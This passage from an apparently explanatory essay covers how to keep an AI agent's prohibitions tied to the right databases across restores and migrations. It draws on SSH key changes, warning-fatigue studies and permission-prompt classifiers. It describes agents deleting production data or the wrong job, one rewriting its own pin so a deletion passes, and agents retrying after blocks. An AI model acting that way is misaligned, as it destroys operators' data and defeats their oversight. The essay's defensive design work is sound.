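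OpenSSH has supported host certificates since 2010, but they mostly suit machines within one organisation. A public service would first have to persuade millions of users to install its signing key.

### GitHub's new key in March 2023

GitHub faced this problem when it found that its private RSA host key had briefly been visible in a public repository. RSA was one of three types of host key it used. According to GitHub's *We updated our RSA SSH host key* (2023), it had no reason to believe that anyone had abused the key, but it replaced it anyway at about 05:00 UTC on 24 March.

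GitHub couldn't safely use the old key to authenticate the new one, because anyone who had copied the old key could pose as GitHub to a client that trusted it and announce their own key. The client couldn't have told which announcement was genuine.

Developers whose clients had stored GitHub's old RSA key saw OpenSSH's changed-key warning, and their connections failed. Some may have seen the warning from about 02:30, when the new key appeared briefly during preparations. Developers whose clients used GitHub's ECDSA or Ed25519 keys were unaffected, because GitHub hadn't changed those.

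Dave Mitchell asked on a Perl developers' mailing list whether GitHub had changed its SSH key or he was seeing an attack. He wrote that he could "fix" the problem by deleting a line from known_hosts. Mottram (2023), in *github changed ssh key?*, replied with a link to GitHub's post.

That post told users to delete the old entry with "ssh-keygen -R github.com" and then add the new key, either by pasting it from the page or by running a command that downloaded it from GitHub's website. GitHub also gave the new key's fingerprint so that users could check it. Both the page and the download came over HTTPS, so trust in the new SSH key depended on GitHub's web certificate, which the leak hadn't affected.

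A user who only deleted the old entry was back at first contact, when an attacker on the same network could have supplied his own key. Doing nothing was also risky, because a client that still trusted the old, leaked RSA key would refuse the real GitHub but accept an impostor who held that key.

Automated systems had nobody present to read the instructions. One participant in a mailing-list thread started by Johnson (2023), *GitHub's new rsa ssh host-key*, reported over 100 emails about failed jobs. GitHub updated its checkout component for automated jobs, but customers who had pinned it to an exact version and used its SSH option had to update it themselves. The hosting company Flying Circus (2023) searched all its customers' virtual machines for the old key and planned to replace it.

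### What counts as evidence for an agent's objects

An SSH server can sign for its next key, but a database has no private key to sign with. Evidence that a change to an agent's paired record of name and identifier is legitimate therefore has to come from the platform or from a person. The table lists some common changes.

| Change | What the check finds | Evidence of succession | What remains uncertain |
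|---|---|---|---|
| Restore from a backup | Old name, new identifier | Platform's log of the restore and the renames | Whether anyone still needs the old database |
| Migration to an upgraded database | Old name, new identifier | Platform's switchover event and the operator's change record | Whether the rule was about the old database or the live one |
| Transfer of a code repository | Same repository ID, new owner | Platform's log and confirmation from both owners | Whether the new owner should have the same access |
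| Employee's new account | Old username, new ID | Personnel record linking both accounts to one person | Whether the employee still has the same job |
| Supplier's new bank account | Same name, new number | Call to a telephone number already on file | Whether the person who answers is authorised to confirm it |

Platform events are the easiest to collect automatically. AWS publishes the progress of a database switchover through its event service, EventBridge, so an enforcement layer could detect prod-orders moving from db-7f3a to db-91c4 as it happens. But the layer has to search by identifier, because AWS organizes event histories by name, and a history can look continuous even when the database has changed.

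A log proves only that an account made a change. The entry is equally accurate if an attacker made the change with a stolen password or an agent made it after misunderstanding its task. An administrator's change record, such as a ticket written before the work began, adds the reason for the change and the name of the person who approved it. This record is stronger evidence when the agent can't write to the ticket system.

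Planned changes need not cause a mismatch. In a migration, the new database has its own identifier before the switchover, so the operator can have that identifier added to the rule first. AWS similarly requires customers who log in with its access policies to list both the blue and the green database. Even after a failure, the operator can usually have the new identifier added in time, because AWS's procedure creates the replacement before giving it the old name.

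### When the old database survives its replacement

Suppose a faulty script damages some of the records in prod-orders on 1 October. The operator renames the damaged database to prod-orders-old, restores the previous night's backup as a new database, db-5d18, and names it prod-orders. The next day an agent is told to remove leftovers, under the old rule "do not delete prod-orders".

The original record pairs prod-orders with db-7f3a, so each database now matches it on one value and the layer asks about both. What the agent may do next depends on how somebody changes the record:

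| Record after the restore | Deleting prod-orders-old (db-7f3a) | Deleting prod-orders (db-5d18) |
|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | Asks | Asks |
| Only the new database | Allows | Blocks |
| Only the old database | Blocks | Allows |
| Both databases | Blocks | Blocks |

Replacing the recorded identifier db-7f3a with db-5d18, as an SSH user would replace an old key, removes the mismatch but also lets the agent delete the old database. That database holds every order placed between the backup and the failure, and perhaps the only traces of what the script did. It may also be the one that a court told the company to preserve. Recording only the old database is worse for the business, since the agent could then delete the live one.

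The prohibition should therefore cover both until somebody decides otherwise. The record can hold a set of pins, each with its own name and end date:

```
action:   delete
rule:     prohibition
targets:
  prod-orders       db-5d18   no end date
  prod-orders-old   db-7f3a   review on 31 December 2026
```

The end date keeps the set from growing with every restore. For a prohibition, reaching that date should trigger a question to the rule's author, because if the protection lapsed automatically, the rule would fail open on a date people may have forgotten. The lawyer whose rule concerned db-7f3a itself would set no end date and would release the database when the case ended.

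A permission can safely lapse, so if an agent may restart prod-orders and that database is replaced, the old database's pin can be removed after a week or two. The new database needs its own pin. An HPKP site had to choose its spare key in advance, but the layer can pin a replacement after an unexpected failure.

Operators sometimes reverse a change. If the backup turns out to be faulty too, they may point the name prod-orders back to db-7f3a, a combination that appears in neither line of the set. A prohibition should still block the deletion, because the name and the identifier both belong to protected databases. If the rule is a permission, the agent should ask first, because the name and the identifier come from different approved entries. Similarly, an agent shouldn't pay one approved supplier's invoice into another's account.

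### Updating a record without a human

Asking a person about every restore would be tedious, particularly for a company that upgrades its databases monthly. The layer can reasonably be allowed to widen a prohibition by itself, but never to narrow one. When the platform's log shows that db-5d18 came from a backup of db-7f3a and took its name, the layer adds db-5d18 to the record, keeps db-7f3a, and tells the rule's author. If the layer has misread the log, the agent can't delete something it should have deleted, and someone can correct that later.

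Widening a permission needs more care, because a mistake lets the agent act on the wrong object. A company might accept a wider permission for restarts if the log shows that the release team's account made the switch and the agent can't use that account, but it probably shouldn't accept one for payments.

Programs that check signatures in DNSSEC, the signature system for internet names, start from a pinned key called a trust anchor. Under the procedure in *Trust Anchor Update* (StJohns, 2007), a current key signs the announcement of a new one, and the program waits before trusting the new key. A thief with a stolen key can announce his own, but the owner has until the end of the wait to notice and revoke the stolen key. According to the RFC Editor's summary, the method protects users even if attackers obtain all but one of the keys in the set.

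The waiting period is 30 days, but Hardaker warns owners against switching to the new key as soon as it ends. An attacker can delay a program's acceptance of the new key by feeding it old replies. If the old key is gone before the program accepts the new one, the program has no valid anchor until an administrator repairs it.

An agent could treat a supplier's new account number in the same way, holding payments to it for 30 days and sending a notice to the address already on file. This helps only if someone at the supplier reads the notice, and a supplier that has closed its old account may not want to wait a month to be paid.

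Automatic updates are most dangerous when the agent itself can cause the change. Suppose a less careful layer replaces pins instead of adding them, and an agent gets the task of moving the company's orders to a cheaper machine:

1. The agent copies db-7f3a into a new database, db-88e2.
2. It renames the old database prod-orders-old and gives the new one the name prod-orders.
3. The layer finds a new identifier under a known name. The platform's log confirms the copy and the renames, so the layer replaces db-7f3a with db-88e2 in the record.
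4. The agent deletes prod-orders-old. Neither its name nor its identifier is on record any more, so the layer allows it.

Every entry in the log is true, and the agent needn't have intended to evade anything. If the copy was incomplete, any orders left out are lost. An agent that can rebuild an object and then rewrite its own pin, directly or by triggering an automatic update, has removed the check. Grigorev's agent did something similar by accident when it overwrote Terraform's state file. A layer that only adds pins would still have db-7f3a on record at step 4 and block the deletion.

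### Who may change the bindings

The agent should be able to read the bindings and propose changes, but not make them. The records therefore belong in an account or on a machine that the agent has no credentials for, rather than in the project folder.

The operator who replaces a database knows what happened to it but may not know about the lawyer's rule. The operator should supply evidence of the replacement, and the rule's author or a named successor should decide whether to remove the old pin. Without a named successor, the rule could protect a database forever if its author leaves the company.

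If a mistake would be serious, a second person can approve the change. Wikimedia's *Github has changed their ssh RSA host key* shows that this can take little work. Wikimedia kept GitHub's key in a shared configuration repository, so updating it meant changing one line. One person uploaded the change, another merged it, and the repository recorded both steps. An agent's bindings could be kept in a similar repository, provided the agent can't approve its own proposals.

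A company can also limit what the agent may do to the objects themselves. AWS's *Authorizing access to Amazon RDS blue/green deployment operations* lists different permissions for switching databases over and for deleting them. A company could let an agent delete leftovers but not rename or switch over anything, which would prevent it from carrying out step 2 above. In a small firm, one person may run the databases, write the rules and approve every change. Denying the agent access to the records still works there, although nobody will catch that person's mistakes.

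## The alarm: what a human is asked, and why warnings get ignored

Platform logs and change records can explain many of the mismatches between a name and an identifier. The enforcement layer has to ask a person about the rest. How carefully that person reads the question probably depends on how often earlier questions mattered, and in most companies few of them will have.

### How many alarms matter

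Suppose a company has pinned 200 objects, and each goes through five benign changes a year, such as renames, restores and upgrades, for a total of 1,000. The company also has one harmful substitution a year, such as a fraudster's bank account under a supplier's name. Assume for simplicity that the agent tries to act after every change, so every change raises an alarm.

Bayes' rule gives the probability that a change is harmful, given that it raised an alarm:

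```
                              P(alarm | harmful) × P(harmful)
P(harmful | alarm) = ─────────────────────────────────────────────────────────────
                     P(alarm | harmful) × P(harmful) + P(alarm | benign) × P(benign)
```

One change in 1,001 is harmful, and every change raises an alarm, so only about 0.1% of alarms come from harmful changes. This is true even though the layer has compared every name and identifier correctly.

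If the layer automatically settles 95% of the benign changes, using evidence such as the platform's log of a restore, P(alarm | benign) falls from 1 to 0.05 and the result is 1/51, or about 2%.

| | Every change raises an alarm | 95% of benign changes settled automatically |
|---|---|---|
| Benign alarms a year | 1,000 | 50 |
| Harmful alarms a year | 1 | 1 |
| Alarms a week | 19 | 1 |
| Share that are harmful | 0.1% | 2.0% |

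The harmful share is still small, but answering one question a week is far less work than answering 19. For half the alarms to involve harmful changes, the layer would have to settle 99.9% of benign changes automatically. Loosening the automatic check to reach that rate is risky, because a looser check may also settle the harmful change without asking anyone.

Some benign changes still need a decision, such as whether the lawyer's rule was about the old prod-orders or its replacement. If ten of the 50 remaining benign alarms raise a question like that, a person's answer matters for 11 of the 51 alarms, or about 22%.

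### Nobody called to check the key

SSH's changed-key warning is the closest precedent for this alarm. In *Do Users Verify SSH Keys?*, Gutmann (2011) wanted to test whether people would notice a false key whose fingerprint closely resembled the real one. To get a baseline, he asked IT support staff at two large organisations with several thousand computer-literate users how many users had called or emailed to verify a changed server key over the past several years.

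The staff couldn't recall or find a record of a single case. Gutmann dropped the experiment because similar fingerprints could hardly lower a count that was already zero.

This covers only inquiries to support staff, and some users may have asked a colleague instead. It also doesn't show that ignoring the warnings did any damage. If every key change in those years was legitimate, the users who ignored the warnings lost nothing and saved time, which would have encouraged them to ignore later ones.

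Gutmann also describes an attack tool that avoids the changed-key warning. It makes the client use a different version of the SSH protocol, for which the user has no stored key, so she sees only the milder prompt for a new server. An enforcement layer could have a similar weakness if it had pinned a database's resource ID and then received another kind of identifier. If the name is on record but the layer can't compare the identifiers, it should stop rather than treat the database as new.

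### Browser warnings

Many people also click through SSL warnings, which browsers show when they can't verify a website's certificate. (SSL is the old name for the encryption behind HTTPS.) *Crying Wolf* (Sunshine, Egelman and colleagues, 2009) tested these warnings on 100 people as they looked up information in a laboratory. On their bank's website, 90% of people using Firefox 2 or Internet Explorer 7 clicked through, compared with 55% using Firefox 3. On a university library's site, the rates were 95% for Firefox 2, 100% for Internet Explorer 7 and 60% for Firefox 3. The researchers concluded that browsers should make the decision for users in most cases.

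Laboratory experiments like this probably overstate how often people ignore warnings. When another team repeated the experiment, more than 40% of participants said the setting had influenced them to click through the warning, because they felt safe there or wanted to finish the task.

In *Alice in Warningland*, Akhawe and Felt (2013) avoided this problem by measuring what people did on their own computers. They collected data on 25.4 million warnings shown to Firefox and Chrome users who had agreed to share their data. The table shows how often users clicked through.

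| Warning | Firefox | Chrome |
|---|---|---|
| Malware | 7.2% | 23.2% |
| Phishing | 9.1% | 18.0% |
| SSL | 33.0% | 70.2% |

The Firefox SSL figure is the weakest of these, since it comes from fewer than 11,000 warnings in pre-release versions.

The malware and phishing rates fit the base-rate argument. Nearly all of those warnings were correct, and most people heeded them. SSL warnings often had harmless causes, and more people ignored them. Felt's *Improving SSL warnings* lists some of these causes, including a wrong computer clock and antivirus software that intercepts connections. A user who clicks through a warning with a harmless cause has made no mistake, but the study couldn't separate these cases from attacks.

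Base rates don't easily explain why Chrome users clicked through SSL warnings twice as often as Firefox users. Akhawe and Felt considered several possible causes:

- Chrome had built-in pins for some important sites and didn't let users click through there. Those warnings weren't in the count, which could account for up to 15 of the 37 percentage points.
- Firefox remembered a user's exception for a site, and Chrome asked again every time. Somebody who turned back from one site but visited another nine times would have a click-through rate of 50% in Firefox and 90% in Chrome.
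- Firefox's warning showed a policeman and had the word "untrusted" in its title.
- Firefox required three clicks to continue. This probably mattered little, since 84% of people who made the first two clicks also made the third.

Chrome's warning also gave the reason for the problem, and the click-through rate ranged from 57% for an expired certificate to 82% for one from an unknown issuer. Firefox gave the reason only in a later dialog, where the reason made little difference. So some Chrome users seem to have read the explanation, or at least reacted to it.

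Google later redesigned Chrome's warning, making the button for turning back prominent and putting the option to proceed behind a link. In a field test that Felt and colleagues published in 2015, the share of users who heeded the warning rose by nearly 30 percentage points. They also wanted users to understand the warning better, but reported that they had failed.

The share of people who ignored warnings ranged from 7% to 100% across the studies. Design and circumstances changed the rate so much that the results are hard to reconcile with the common belief that users ignore every warning. The redesign also suggests that a warning can steer people to the safe choice without teaching them anything. That is good enough when turning back is always safe, but less useful when the program needs information from the person, such as what a rule meant.

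### Comparing long strings

Even a person who wants to check an identifier may get it wrong. In *The Effect of Length on Key Fingerprint Verification Security and Usability*, Turner, Shahandashti and Petrie (2023) asked 162 people to compare pairs of numeric fingerprints on a screen. Each person saw 20 pairs, all of the same length. Twelve were identical, four were completely different, and four differed in only one block of five digits, just past the middle, where people tend to pay less attention.

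| Length | Near-matches wrongly accepted | Identical pairs wrongly rejected |
|---|---|---|
| 20 digits | 13.2% | 0.9% |
| 40 digits | 30.9% | 2.7% |
| 60 digits | 43.5% | 2.0% |

The messaging services Signal and WhatsApp use 60-digit numbers. At that length, 31% of participants missed all four near-matches. A busy employee would probably do worse, because the participants had nothing to do but compare numbers, and the researchers had already excluded anyone who accepted two completely different numbers as a match.

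An attacker needs a lot of computing power to produce a near-match for a long fingerprint. Database identifiers are shorter, and two can look alike by chance, as db-7f3a and db-7f3e do. Software should therefore compare them and show the result in words, leaving the person to decide only what software can't.

### Approval requests from agents

In *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem*, Wang, Li and Tian (2026) examined 21 agent systems in production and found that 15 ask people to approve individual operations. They describe the result as approval fatigue, in which the user becomes an "OK-button machine". A request such as "refactor the authentication module" can lead to dozens of prompts, one for each file write, shell command or call to another service.

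Users can often stop the prompts by clicking "always allow", but each click widens the agent's permissions. Only two of the 21 systems offered any way to narrow them again. Wang and colleagues' account of fatigue is plausible, but they worked from public documentation and papers and did no user study to measure it.

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reported that Claude Code users accepted 93% of permission prompts, and its *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) gives a later figure of 97%. By June 2026, 62% of users had either clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands or used a mode that skips the prompts.

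A 97% approval rate doesn't prove that reviewers are careless, because a perfectly careful reviewer would also approve 97% of commands if 97% were safe.

Anthropic's experiment with 1,053 paid testers is better evidence. They worked on coding tasks in a test environment, and once in each session the text of a permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command. Nothing dangerous ran if they approved it. Only 143 testers (13.6%) rejected it. The rejection rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

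The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not what for. They also had no data of their own to lose, which may have made them less careful than a developer at work. Anthropic ran the study to support a product that replaces these prompts, so an independent replication would be valuable.

That product, auto mode, passes most risky commands to a classifier, a separate model that decides whether to block them. It caught 89% of the same planted commands. Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* (2026) introduced auto mode as a research preview in March, and the company made it the default for several plans in August.

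Given these results, the classifier seems to be a better reviewer than a person for obviously destructive commands. But a company still has a reason to ask people about mismatches, because the classifier can't know what a lawyer meant by prod-orders in March. In one case from Anthropic's incident log, a user said "cancel my job", and the agent tried to delete the job with the most similar name. Auto mode should now block this, but somebody still has to say which job the user meant.

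The classifier also doesn't receive the output of the agent's tools, so that hostile text in a web page can't influence it. If the user never mentioned job abc123, then, the classifier can't distinguish between an identifier the agent looked up and one it invented. A paired record would supply that link. In an earlier test on 52 real cases where an agent had gone too far, the classifier missed 17%. Anthropic still recommends human review for high-stakes changes to production systems.

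### What the question should contain

Claude Code users who approve nearly every command reject 39% of the plans the agent shows them. This suggests that people read the text and object when they have an opinion about its subject. It doesn't show that they catch dangers, since some of them probably just want a different design.

A mismatch question should therefore be about the rule and its object. Suppose an agent is cleaning up after an upgrade and wants to delete prod-orders-old1. The layer could show the rule's author this:

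```
ON HOLD: delete the database prod-orders-old1

Your rule of 3 March 2026: "do not delete prod-orders"

                When you made the rule    Now
  Name          prod-orders               prod-orders-old1   CHANGED
  Identifier    db-7f3a                   db-7f3a            same

The name prod-orders now belongs to db-91c4,
  created 9 October 2026 by m.ortiz
  given the name on 12 October 2026 by m.ortiz (upgrade)

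What was your rule about?
  1. This database, whatever its name    -> keep it
  2. The live database, now db-91c4      -> protect db-91c4, delete this one
  3. I'm not sure                        -> keep it

If you don't answer, the database stays.
```

The first line gives the pending action, because the same mismatch matters much more for a deletion than for a restart. The old and new values appear side by side, with the result of the comparison stated in words. The creation date and the operator's account name, m.ortiz, help the author recognise a change they already know about, or notice that m.ortiz left the company in August.

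The user has to choose between two descriptions of their own rule. There is no "approve" button, because somebody who has approved a thousand commands would click it out of habit. They can still choose the second answer without thinking, particularly if they learn that it dismisses the question. Listing the safe answer first helps a little.

As with a first binding, none of the alarm's text should come from the agent. Anthropic removes the agent's own messages before its classifier reads a session, because an agent can produce a persuasive reason for a bad command. Such a reason could also persuade the person reading the alarm.

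The question should go to the rule's author or named successor, like any other change to the record. The employee who gave the agent the clean-up task wants it finished, much as an SSH user wants to log in, and so may ignore the warning.

Each answer should update the record so that the layer doesn't ask again about the same pair, as Firefox did for certificates. But the answer should cover only that rule and that pair of values, or it would become another "always allow".

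### Refuse, delay or ask

Instead of asking a human about a mismatch, the layer could refuse outright, as browsers did under HPKP, or wait for a set time and then go ahead unless somebody objects.

| Response | After a harmless change | After a harmful change | If nobody is watching |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refuse without an override | Work stops until the owner corrects the record | The agent doesn't act | The agent doesn't act |
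| Delay, then go ahead | Work is late | The agent acts unless somebody objects in time | The agent acts |
| Ask, and refuse by default | Work waits for an answer | The agent acts only if the answer is wrong | The agent doesn't act |

Refusing is the best choice when a wrong answer would be disastrous and a legitimate change is unlikely, as with the only copy of records under a court order. It also makes sense when nobody available could know the answer. For ordinary databases that operators upgrade every month, refusing would stop a lot of useful work.

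A delay doesn't require anyone to answer, so it causes little fatigue, but it protects only if somebody happens to look. It works better in addition to a question. If the rule's author chooses "delete this one" by mistake, a 48-hour wait like the one Railway now applies to deletions would still give the company time to recover its data.

A question that defaults to refusal suits most other cases. If the author ignores it, the database stays unchanged. This is an advantage over a warning on a web page, where the user has a strong reason to click through to see the page.

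Refusing an action can do harm, though. If an agent has permission to restart a failed database but the name and identifier disagree, the shop stays offline until somebody answers. The layer should send such a question to whoever is on call, and then to a second person if the first doesn't reply.

### What an agent does while it waits

If an agent running overnight finds a mismatch at 2 a.m., only the affected action has to wait. If it has six leftover databases to delete and one has a mismatch, it can delete the other five, provided they really are separate.

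Anthropic instructs the agent to respond to a block by finding a safer path, not by looking for another way to get the same result. Because an agent may keep trying anyway, Claude Code stops it and asks a human after three blocks in a row or 20 in one session. If there is no one to ask, Claude Code ends the process.

Ending the process is safe before a deletion but can be harmful in the middle of a migration, when the shop's software may already have lost its connection to the old database. The layer should therefore check every target before a job with several steps begins. The user is then also asked while she is still at her desk. Wang and colleagues similarly propose that the system look for ambiguities in a task's instructions before the agent starts work.

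Questions also need to reach someone who is away from the agent's screen. In Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production*, an engineer named Kai describes a prototype that sent sensitive actions to Slack for a human to review. He dropped the prototype when auto mode arrived, but he still reviews each action himself when the agent's work affects other teams.

Several questions may accumulate overnight. The layer can group those with the same cause, such as one upgrade that renamed 12 databases, but it should list the databases and let the author treat any of them differently. A single "accept all" button for unrelated changes would bring back the habit the design is meant to prevent.

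### When the stakes don't justify a question

Each question takes time and makes the next one slightly easier to ignore. As a rough guide, asking is better than simply letting the agent act if

```
chance that the change is harmful
  × chance that the person catches it
  × loss if nobody does
```

is greater than the cost of the question. Suppose a question takes $5 of somebody's time and people catch 13.6% of harmful changes, as Anthropic's testers did. If 0.1% of alarms are harmful, asking pays only when the loss would exceed about $37,000. If 2% are harmful, the figure falls to about $1,900. If a better question raised the catch rate to one half, it would fall to about $500.

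The numbers are only illustrative, and they leave out benign changes where the company needs to know what the author meant. But they show how much handling benign changes automatically can increase the value of each remaining question.

Below the threshold, if the action is easy to undo, such as restarting a test database, the layer can let the agent go ahead and record the mismatch in a weekly summary. Claude Code similarly lets an agent edit project files without a check, because users can review those edits later through version control. If the action can't be undone but isn't worth much, such as deleting an old test database to save $3 a month, the layer can refuse and record the refusal in the same summary.

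The layer shouldn't rely on the agent's estimate of the stakes. The PocketOS agent mistook its deletion for a minor fix in staging. A fixed list of actions that always require asking a human is cruder but harder to get wrong. The list could include deletions in production and payments to a new account number.

### Will people approve anyway?

People may still click whatever lets the work continue, and Gutmann's inquiry and Anthropic's experiment both support that concern. But the prompts that SSH users and Claude Code users see are either frequent or hard to understand, and they usually don't indicate a real problem. A company can design how often its own layer prompts people and what the prompts are about.

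The evidence for making questions rare is decent but limited. Anthropic's testers caught more than three times as many dangerous commands early in a session as after 50 prompts, but even early on, about five out of six approved the command. One question a week is much rarer than anything in that study. The author might pay it more attention, or might have forgotten by then what it means.

The evidence for specific content is more indirect. Chrome users responded differently to different reasons, and many more people heeded the redesigned warning, though they didn't understand it. Nobody appears to have tested whether people correctly answer a question like the one about prod-orders. They would probably do better than with a bare shell command, since the question concerns a rule they wrote. Even so, a company shouldn't rely only on a person's answer to avoid losing a database.

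The company could measure its own catch rate, as Anthropic did, by occasionally sending a test question that contains a false change, with safeguards so that no answer can cause a real action. Adding 12 tests a year to the 51 real alarms would also raise the share of questions involving a change the person ought to reject to 13 out of 63, or about one in five. People would then have a practical reason to read each question, although some would resent the extra work. If they still missed most of the tests, the company would know to switch to outright refusal for its most important objects.
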